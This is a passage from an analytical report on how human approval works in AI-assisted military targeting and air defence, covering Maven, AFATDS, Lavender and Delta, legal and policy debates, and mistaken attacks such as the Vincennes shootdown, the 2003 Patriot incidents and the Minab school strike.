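| Information | The age of the last radar report, the reasons for the label, and a source that doesn't depend on the classifier | The screen shows only a symbol and a button |
| Time | Enough of the 84 seconds to check flight plans and call civilian controllers | Several other tracks need an answer in the same 84 seconds |
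| Understanding | Knowledge of the software's typical mistakes, such as how it treats aircraft with dead radios | Training covered only which buttons to press |
| Authority | The power to order this act under the rules now in force | The officer may launch the fighter, but the same click also authorises a shot |
| Freedom to refuse | A practical way to say "no" or "wait", without punishment for a reasonable refusal | Every refusal needs a written defence, and approvals need none |

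Time is the easiest condition to test. If the officer has 84 seconds and needs ten to read the recommendation, 25 to look through the flight plans and 40 to reach civilian air traffic control, nine are left to decide. If a second aircraft needs the same checks, even a conscientious officer can't finish both sets alone in that time.

Understanding the software is harder. The officer doesn't need to know how a neural network works, but should know when to distrust the output. Holland Michel doubts that users can always do this, because complex systems fail in ways that their developers didn't anticipate in testing, and an enemy will try to cause such failures. Training can cover known weaknesses, but for unknown ones the officer has to rely on other evidence about the aircraft.

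How fully an approval must meet these conditions depends on the action it authorises. For launching a fighter to look, a quick check of the track and of the officer's own authority may be enough, since a mistaken launch mostly wastes fuel and reduces readiness, though the consequences could be worse in a tense border area. Firing a missile at an unidentified aircraft requires all five conditions. Launching the fighter also gives staff more time before deciding whether to fire. During the 6.6 minutes it needs to reach the aircraft, they can call controllers, try other radio frequencies and look for a missing civilian flight. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise such "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

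### The case for relying on commanders

Some officials and analysts think the existing arrangements are sound because the law already binds the commander, who is responsible for the attack, and new rules for software would add little. The White House's summary of NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the aim as "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, supports placing accountability with the leaders and commanders who already hold authority.

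There is a strong case for letting commanders decide how much review a target needs and holding them responsible for the result. Commanders have always acted on information from scouts, radar crews and allies that they couldn't verify themselves, and the law judges them on what they could reasonably know at the time. A commander who must answer for a bad attack has a reason to test the software, restrict its use and question its results. Commanders can also adapt their review to the situation. A fixed rule of two minutes per target would suit a planned strike on a warehouse but could leave a ship too little time to stop a supersonic missile.

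The main reply is that responsibility applies mostly after the harm is done. It gives the officer a motive to check the track, but the officer may still lack the flight plan or the time to read it. Responsibility may also be hard to enforce. The ICRC expects decision-support software to complicate criminal cases against individuals. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly believed a false label may have committed no crime. The commander can then blame the supplier, who can in turn blame the data.

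Faulty human intelligence causes the same difficulty, as defenders of the existing system can point out, but an officer can ask an analyst what they saw and how sure they are. Some software gives the officer no equivalent way to check. Command responsibility therefore seems necessary, but insufficient unless the commander also has a duty to give approvers what they need.

### The case that a bare yes is a formality

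Critics of current practice argue that the law requires somebody to judge whether an aircraft is a military objective and whether the expected harm is excessive. A person who has only a symbol and a few seconds can't make either judgment, they say, so the click to approve does nothing to protect the people on board. It may also do harm, because it lets a government claim that a human decided and leaves a junior officer to take the blame. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should immediately stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have put safeguards in place, including limits on speed and scale that suit human cognitive capacities.

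One objection is that the conditions can be met to varying degrees. No officer in any war has had complete information, and even a hurried approver may notice that a "bomber" is following an airline route. Another is that critics often assume people will defer to machines. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports an experiment that found no such automation bias in approvals of strikes, but calls it a single study with clear limitations. A moratorium would also have drawbacks. The ICRC acknowledges that well-designed software could help commanders take account of more information, and forgoing it could mean more ordinary human mistakes.

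These objections weaken the case for a moratorium more than the case for the conditions. An approver who distrusts the machine but has no other evidence is no better able to tell an airliner from a bomber than one who trusts it. Distrust will prevent some wrongful attacks but also some justified ones.

### More lawful targets, less restraint

Both of those positions concern mistakes. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, worry that software that works could still lead to far more destruction. They argue that this could happen even if every target it finds is lawful and every approver has all the information and time they need.

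They begin with the structure of the law, which forbids some attacks and permits others but doesn't oblige anyone to attack every lawful target. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process more targets. Software removes that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. At that rate, the system would produce 18,250 in a year.

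Proportionality doesn't stop expected civilian deaths from growing with the number of attacks, because it applies to each attack separately. Suppose each attack is expected to kill one civilian, and each target is important enough to make that lawful. A hundred attacks would be expected to kill 100 civilians, and 18,250 attacks would be expected to kill 18,250. An honest approver could review every attack carefully and find no legal reason to refuse any.

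Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the law for strikes that use decision support. One version would presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow harm to civilians only when the target has high value. Shereshevsky concedes that states would have to agree on what "high value" means, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

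The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky also says. A force with a long target list may still lack the aircraft and bombs to attack everything on it, and a government determined to cause wide destruction might do so without software. It is an open question how much less Gaza would have suffered without the software. Supporters of faster targeting can also argue that destroying an army quickly may end a war sooner, though that depends on the enemy giving up. Much of the argument would also apply to a force that hired more analysts.

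This argument has little force for air defence at the base, where the attacker decides how many aircraft arrive. It matters much more for planned bombing, where it is also relevant to the time condition. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 50 targets a day takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. A headquarters can add approvers, attack fewer targets or shorten the reviews. Only attacking fewer targets preserves the restraint that Shereshevsky and Shany have in mind.

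### UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. By June 2026 the talks had not produced a treaty, and Human Rights Watch and other groups were still calling for one. Decision-support software is not the main subject of these talks.

Governments and other participants discussed military AI more broadly in separate informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, held under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58. Summits outside the UN have produced declarations on "responsible" military AI, but Human Rights Watch says such vague language may obscure duties that states already have.

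Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, set up a new process for it, or give it no special treatment. They think the evidence could justify any of the three and that the choice will depend on political will. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would leave a loophole, because a government could add an approval button to a weapon and claim that the treaty no longer applied.

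### The Anthropic dispute and Congress

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company can limit military use of its products by contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. NSPM-11 goes further, ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If that policy lasts, requirements for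 human control will have to come from the Pentagon or Congress.

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, successive defence bills require the Pentagon to brief Congress on changes to Directive 3000.09, report each year on lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive's review. None of these requirements gives an approver more time or better evidence.

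The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further. The House committee's version would require an updated policy with procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. The Senate committee's version, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require "ultimate human responsibility". Part of that requirement is that operators have adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and that systems record the data and logic behind target selection. The Senate version would also forbid using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

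The record-keeping rule could be the most useful part for judging approvals, because investigators could find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong and what the approver had seen. But the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the systems work, faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The bill was not yet law in early December, and the House and Senate still had differences to settle, according to Aviation Week.

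## How is human approval organised in the targeting systems now in use?

The people who build each system and the commanders who set it up will decide what an approver sees until Congress or the Pentagon settles what an approver must see. Armed forces publish parts of these arrangements and keep the rest secret. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that people without privileged access will find it hard to identify what such software did in a particular attack.

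### From a satellite image to a fire order

The Maven Smart System is the best-known US decision-support system for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. Palantir develops the system, and the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps shaped it through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. These begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made the software central to its targeting.

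*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account of the corps's workflow, based on interviews and observation of one exercise. It leaves out technical details because the system is in operational use. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a wood.

Image-recognition programs scan imagery and mark anything that resembles a launcher, a towed gun, a radar or a ship. According to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, these detections appear live on a Maven map layer for the entire staff, from the imagery analysts to the artillery intelligence officer. Many people may therefore see an object marked as a launcher before an analyst has confirmed that it is one.

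**Nomination.** Analysts review the highlighted image. Staff then identify and locate the object, narrow the list to targets they may lawfully attack, and rank those by priority. Probasco says people practise these steps with the software's help, but doesn't say how much of the filtering Maven does.

There is less public evidence about how the software pairs aircraft and munitions with targets. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a press review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, it works out which aircraft, carrying which munitions, is closest to the target. How it weighs distance against civilian harm and how many options a commander sees are not public.

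**Review and approval.** A user submits a request to strike, and the chain of command approves or refuses it. Maven can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance, so an approver may see less than the analyst who nominated the launcher. Once someone approves, the software sends the target and the fire order to an artillery unit. The press review describes this as "a single click by a human", which may be accurate for the last step but leaves out everyone who looked at the launcher earlier. The official descriptions list the people involved but don't give the time each one spends.

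CSIS's recent *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on video demonstrations, Manson's interviews and reporting from the Iran war. The demonstrations are good evidence of what the software's controls do, but poor evidence of how tired staff use them.

### Which fire missions stop for a person

Maven can pass artillery targets to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the software that the Army and Marine Corps use to plan and control artillery fire. According to FAS's *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, the software follows the commander's guidance to match each target with the most effective weapon available. It then moves the mission from one headquarters to the next. Staff can set intervention points, rules that hold certain missions until an operator deals with them. Missions that match none of these rules continue automatically.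 *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander* (Bailey, 2014) lists setting these points among users' ordinary tasks, so a unit can change them without new software.

Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, follows one mission through an early version:

1. An intelligence system or a radar aircraft reports an enemy surface-to-surface missile.
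2. AFATDS checks the commander's list of high-payoff targets and selects a weapon.
3. It finds that the weapon's path would cross an air corridor.
4. An amber warning appears in the operator's "intervention window", and the operator presses OK.
5. The request goes to an Army liaison team at the air operations centre, where someone approves or denies it.
6. If the answer is yes, AFATDS sends the mission to the firing unit.

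The two people in this sequence check whether the shot would endanger friendly aircraft, so their approval is a clearance of fires. The software does not prompt either of them to confirm that the object is an enemy missile. The sensor made that identification, and the commander had already decided that missiles of this kind were worth attacking. Unless another rule stops the mission, that general decision replaces a judgement about this particular object.

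Hughes adds that an "optimum system" could drop the first operator's step, and that AFATDS "was planned to operate" this way. In practice, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff report in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper, leaders usually still confirm with airspace managers before they authorise a mission, even though AFATDS has checked it. The paper suggests this is probably because leaders doubt that the software has the latest positions.

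The real settings are not public, but an invented set shows how much depends on them:

```
STOP the mission for an operator if any of these is true:
  R1  the shell's path crosses an active air corridor
  R2  the target is within 500 metres of a no-fire area
  R3  the mission uses rockets
Otherwise PASS the mission to the guns.
```

Suppose a headquarters handles 200 missions in a day and these rules stop 30 of them. If ten of the 200 targets are misidentified and the mistakes are spread evenly, eight or nine of the ten pass without a stop. An operator might notice the other one or two by luck, since the three rules concern airspace, protected places and the type of weapon, not the target's identity. A fourth rule, such as "stop if only one sensor has reported the target", would prompt a person to consider identity, but it would also stop more missions.

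Even when a mission isn't stopped, a human may already have considered it. A soldier with binoculars may have called for the fire, or a commander may have approved the target in Maven. The gun crew still has to load and fire, but coordinates tell them little about what is there. The number of people who examine a target therefore depends on the settings of two programs, and an officer who approves a target in Maven assuming that someone at the guns will check it again could be wrong.

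Lowrance and colleagues propose software that adjusts the number of checks. Their controller would compare the classifier's confidence with the risk the commander is willing to accept at that moment. Confident detections would skip the analyst's review, while doubtful ones would wait for a person. A human would still verify and authorise every attack.

This would save time where the classifier is reliable. But the same paper notes that a program trained on summer images of exposed vehicles is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden ones in winter, and its confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. The person at the last stage might then be the first to look at the target, and the screen would give the impression that the earlier stages went well. Soldiers using Maven had a similar problem when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse. They noticed and worked with the developers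 to improve it, but a unit with less practice might have missed the problem.

### Maven's spread and the war with Iran

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, a formal status meant to secure its funding and extend its use across the military. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that every combatant command already had licences by then, and that the system had 20,000 active users in 2025. The Marine Corps had restricted Maven to selected units on a secret network. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, under an agreement that took effect on 1 October 2026. About 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. Most of them probably never approve an attack, because the Marines also use Maven for routine work such as situation reports.

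Terrill cites defence officials who credit Maven with helping US forces find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the system was supporting those operations. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. It also cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Anthropic's Claude processed classified intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets.

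"Supported" could mean that Maven proposed a target nobody knew about, or that it stored the coordinates of an air base that had been on a list for years. The 13,500 strikes therefore can't be read as 13,500 machine recommendations that somebody accepted. Hudson, who wants Congress to suspend such systems after grave civilian harm, concedes that the reports don't establish that AI chose every target independently. The Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played in the Minab school strike.

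### How much time a thousand targets leave

The United States and Israel hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, according to NPR's *Fresh Air*. A single approval cell reviewing them one at a time would have had about 86 seconds for each, almost exactly what the officer at the base has for a single aircraft. Twenty cells working in parallel would have had nearly 29 minutes for each target. The real number of cells is not public, and two countries shared the work.

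Staffs prepare many targets long before the day of the strikes, but the calculation also assumes that all the reviewing happened on that day. Lowrance and colleagues put the usual lead time for deliberate targeting at 24 to 96 hours, and some targets wait on lists for much longer. If one cell had listed 800 of the thousand targets over the previous 60 days, working around the clock, it could have spent 108 minutes on each. The 200 new targets would then have had just over seven minutes each on the day.

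Preparing targets early gives reviewers time, but the information ages. A review in January can't reveal what moved into the building in February. Outdated intelligence is the early explanation for what happened at Minab. Prepared targets therefore need another check shortly before the attack. At ten minutes each, a thousand checks take about 167 hours of work. Finishing them in a day would require seven people working at all times, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

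Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each cell processed 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, the larger one could spend 16 hours of labour on each target and the smaller one under ten minutes. Much of the work that disappeared was collecting data and passing it along by hand, which is no loss. But some of those 2,000 people could also have noticed when a target looked wrong, and no published figure separates the two kinds of work.

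Army leaders want to speed up targeting, and Probasco describes their goal as having units make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to attack. A single approver would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. Fifty approvers would have three minutes each, which might be enough for tanks in open desert but far too little for a house in a town. Lowrance and colleagues similarly recommend giving several officers the authority to approve targets and letting a busy headquarters pass targets to a quieter one.

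Only records of the reviews themselves, not these totals, could establish that anyone in the Iran war rushed a review. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Lavender and Gospel

Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers gave the journalist Yuval Abraham a figure for the length of reviews, but the army disputes their account. His April 2024 article for +972 Magazine and Local Call is about Lavender, a system that marks people. An earlier article by Abraham described Gospel, which marks buildings.

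According to the officers' account, as summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list held as many as 37,000 names at one point. One source in the article, archived by the AI Incident Database, recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male. The article also reports that early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind them, although the army knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

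The army rejected this in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it "directs its strikes only towards military targets and military operatives". It denied using AI to identify militants, described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. The Washington Times (2024) noted that Abraham is "not a dispassionate observer", because he had written that Israel bombed a close friend's home. The army was defending its own conduct and did not open its systems to outsiders. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says nobody can fully judge the claims without that access, but reads the evidence as pointing to speed more than accuracy. Some of the conflict could be between rules and practice, since officers under pressure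 may skip an independent examination that the army requires. The two sides also disagree about what the rules were, and only the written orders could settle that.

If the 10 per cent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were errors. The system may therefore have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas, according to an essay from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not a count of people killed.

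The content of the reported check is more troubling than its length. Confirming that a target is male can expose a mistake only when the person is a woman or a girl. It cannot identify a man wrongly targeted because of his name or a cousin in Hamas, and spending 20 minutes on the same check would hardly help him.

The number of names did not force anyone to review each one in 20 seconds. According to the Lieber essay, Lavender produced the 37,000 recommendations in six weeks, or about 880 a day. One person spending 20 seconds on each would have needed about five hours a day. Spending 20 minutes on each would have taken 37 analysts working eight-hour days. An army at war may have had better uses for 37 people who could read raw intelligence, but if the officers' account is true, somebody made that judgement.

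Later reporting also puts more weight on commanders' choices. Manson discussed the gap between American and Israeli standards in GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026). US officials who had analysed Israel's approach told Manson that they considered it lawful but described Israel as "leaning in towards autonomous processes". These officials are unnamed and come from an allied government, and many lawyers would dispute their legal conclusion. Their comments draw attention to the fact that people, not software, set the score at which a person becomes a potential target and the number of civilian deaths that a commander will accept for one attack.

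The first limit also affects the error rate. Suppose a strict cut-off produces 10,000 names, of which 4 per cent are wrong, and a looser one produces 37,000, of which 10 per cent are wrong. The looser cut-off adds 27,000 names and 3,300 errors, so about one in eight of the extra names is a mistake. The 37,000 and the 10 per cent come from the reporting, while the figures for the strict cut-off are hypothetical. The officer who reviews the resulting names may not know that anyone chose a cut-off.

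In March 2026 the journalist Jacob Ward wrote in a social media post that "those same systems are running over Iran", and Common Dreams reproduced the claim. The post is much weaker evidence than the testimony about Gaza.

### Delta, and what happens when nobody answers

Ukraine's Delta is mainly a shared digital map. Units add what their drones, sensors and scouts have found, and other units use it to plan and coordinate attacks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta with Maven, Gospel and Lavender because all use data and software to support decisions, usually about targets, but they stress that the systems differ substantially. Ukraine has published little about who approves an attack once a target is on the map.

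*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022. Ukrainian forces did the firing, so, unlike in the other cases, whoever approved a shot served in a different army from the one whose software had found the target. That person would have had trouble finding out from the analyst how sure the analyst was.

| System | Who approves | What that person sees | Time for each target | If that person does nothing |
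|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | The chain of command | A display that depends on role and clearance | Not public | No fire order goes to the artillery |
| AFATDS | The operator at an intervention point, and air liaison staff if airspace is involved | The mission and the reason for the warning | Not public | A held mission waits; one that matches no rule has already gone ahead |
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | An intelligence officer | A name from the list, and enough to tell the person's sex | About 20 seconds | Presumably no attack, but the name stays on the list |
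| Lavender, as the army describes it | Analysts examine each target; the statement doesn't say who approves | Intelligence from several sources | Not public | Presumably no attack |
| Delta | Not public | A shared map | Not public | Not public |

Maven and Lavender both appear to work by consent, meaning that a person must approve each attack. AFATDS can also work this way if a commander sets it to stop every mission for review. Under narrower intervention rules, some missions never reach an officer. This isn't management by exception either, because the officer has no chance to refuse them. For those missions, the person who wrote the rules made the last human choice at that headquarters, perhaps weeks earlier and with other targets in mind.

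## What went wrong in known cases of mistaken attack?

Armed forces rarely publish what an approver saw before a successful attack. They sometimes do after a serious mistake, and the fullest account is almost 40 years old. These cases show how approval can fail but not how often, because nobody has counted the wrong recommendations that approvers refused.

### Iran Air 655 and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the attack, with comments by General George Crist, who led Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.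 The ship's Aegis system had recorded its data on tape, so Fogarty could compare the recordings with the crew's recollections.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A round had stuck in one of its guns, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but it was of little help because the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

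Events then moved quickly (times are GMT):

- **06:47:** Radar detects the aircraft 87 kilometres away. An operator labels it "unknown – assumed enemy".
- **06:50:** The identification supervisor reports a transponder code that the ship associates with Iranian F-14s. Another crew member tags the track "F-14" on the large screen.
- **06:51:** The ship reports that it will fire at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turns away. The task force commander agrees but tells the ship to warn the aircraft first.
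- **06:52:** The aircraft reaches 37 kilometres, and Captain Will Rogers holds fire.
- **06:54:** Rogers fires when the aircraft is about 18 kilometres away.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crist estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats took up most of his attention.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
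|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which suggested an F-14 |
| Altitude near firing | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near firing | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the airway, about six kilometres from its centreline | Off the line that airliners usually flew |

Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, although people sometimes say that it had and that the crew ignored it. Crowe wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell how big the aircraft was. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, so the recorded code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that it was one. The large screen in front of Rogers showed "F-14" because a crew member had typed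 it in.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information Aegis generated. The sensor readings support that conclusion, but the aircraft was labelled a fighter on the big screen, which would have misled a captain who trusted every label.

### Where the F-14 and the dive came from

The false identification began with a design fault. To read a transponder, the identification supervisor had to set the equipment to a particular distance from the ship. When he selected the airliner at take-off, the equipment picked up replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and it stayed set to that area for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor may therefore have read the code correctly but assigned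 it to the wrong aircraft. A colleague who challenged the airliner's transponder again received only a Mode III reply, but the airliner remained labelled as an F-14.

The large screen couldn't show altitude in real time, so crew members had to read it from a small display at their own consoles. That display gave a number but not a trend, so they had to remember an earlier reading to know whether the aircraft was climbing. In the last half-minute before the decision, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty suggested that he had misread the display, or had called out distances that others took for altitudes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigation raised the possibility of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously fits new evidence to the story they already expect.

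The figure of 7,800 feet was the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

The reported speed may have a simpler explanation, which Fogarty didn't propose: the crew may have read the speed of a different object. The airliner's track number on the data link between ships was first 4474 and later 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds. By then 4474 referred to another object 200 kilometres away, moving at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the airliner. The similar speeds could be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out two objects sharing the number 4131, but his published opinions don't discuss the reuse of 4474.

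### Correct data that nobody used

Rogers's main adviser on air defence didn't check the display directly in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing, before telling Rogers that it was descending. The adviser testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This was more a habit of trusting colleagues than a rejection of the computer, although the case is often cited as an example of people distrusting correct data. Trusting colleagues serves a crew well most of the time.

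One officer correctly saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The officer said it once, more than two minutes before the missile launch, while the coordinator kept repeating his own reports and was eventually shouting.

The case is also, rightly, a standard example of poor display design. Crowe wanted the large screen to show altitude, perhaps with the word "ascending" or "descending", and Fogarty wanted the transponder equipment to follow the selected track automatically. Work's suggestion that better data processing might have prevented the shootdown makes sense if it means changes like these, because the radar's measurements were already accurate.

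The two senior officers disagreed about whether the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because without the F-14 label the track would still have been an assumed enemy, flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. I think a reader of Fogarty's opinions would side with Crist, since Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. But Crowe's argument exposes a different weakness, because if a correct altitude couldn't have saved the airliner, the crew's procedures left it almost no way to show that it was harmless.

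Rogers took the airliner's silence as a sign that it was hostile. The Vincennes had sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but Fogarty found that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. He thought the pilot, busy with the climb, probably wasn't listening to the civilian frequency. An attacker would have been silent too, so Rogers could infer very little from the lack of a reply.

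The captain of the nearby frigate Sides, which tracked the same aircraft, judged it no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrim flight and telling an officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain's judgement is weaker evidence against Rogers than it seems, because the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes and would only pass the Sides.

Most of the rules of engagement are missing from the public version. Under the rules that remain, the captain's primary responsibility is to defend the ship from an attack or the threat of an imminent one. Fogarty found that the shot complied with the rules, given the information Rogers had, and recommended no discipline. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn.

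The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Without the tapes, that account might have been hard to disprove.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. This time the software supplied the wrong identity.

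The first was a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning to a base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The next, in early April, was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The system classified it as a ballistic missile. Two men died in the Tornado and one in the F/A-18.

According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot crew sees its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The computers classify objects the same way in manual mode (management by consent) and auto-fire mode (management by exception). Manual mode therefore protects a misclassified friendly aircraft only if the operator has a reason to doubt the icon and time to act on that doubt.

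The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined the shootdowns. Its full report is classified, and the public summary omits which mode each battery was in and how long the crews had. US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had "fired in perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. That suggests a person made the decision. The batteries had no general air-defence role in the war, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so the rules allowed the crew to fire once the Tornado was wrongly labelled as one.

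The board found three main problems:

- **Identification:** The transponder system that was supposed to mark friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado itself.
- **Isolation:** Batteries, ships and radar aircraft didn't reliably share what they knew. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters.
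- **Operation:** The procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but mistakes made up a much larger share of its engagements. Of the 11 engagements in the board's summary, nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so when a crew fired, there was roughly an 18 per cent chance that it was firing at its own side. That error rate made trust in the system dangerous, and an operator who had trained mostly on missile attacks would have had little reason to expect it.

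An Army briefing from the time also points to training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had "atrophied". According to The Register (2004), a British verdict on the Tornado similarly mentioned inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

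The board wanted operators to have more control, and SpaceNews summed up its conclusion as too much autonomy. But control alone would have done little to help a crew whose only information was the icon. The board therefore also called for better identification and shared data, and suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft.

In a third friendly-fire incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

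### The Minab school strike

Nobody at Minab had to identify an approaching aircraft in minutes. The strike hit a building at a fixed address.

At around 10:45 local time on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) found from imagery that a fence had separated the school from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The information needed to correct the target record had therefore been visible in overhead imagery for at least nine years.

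How the school became a target is known only from press reports, which mostly rely on unnamed sources. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, people familiar with a preliminary US inquiry said that Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

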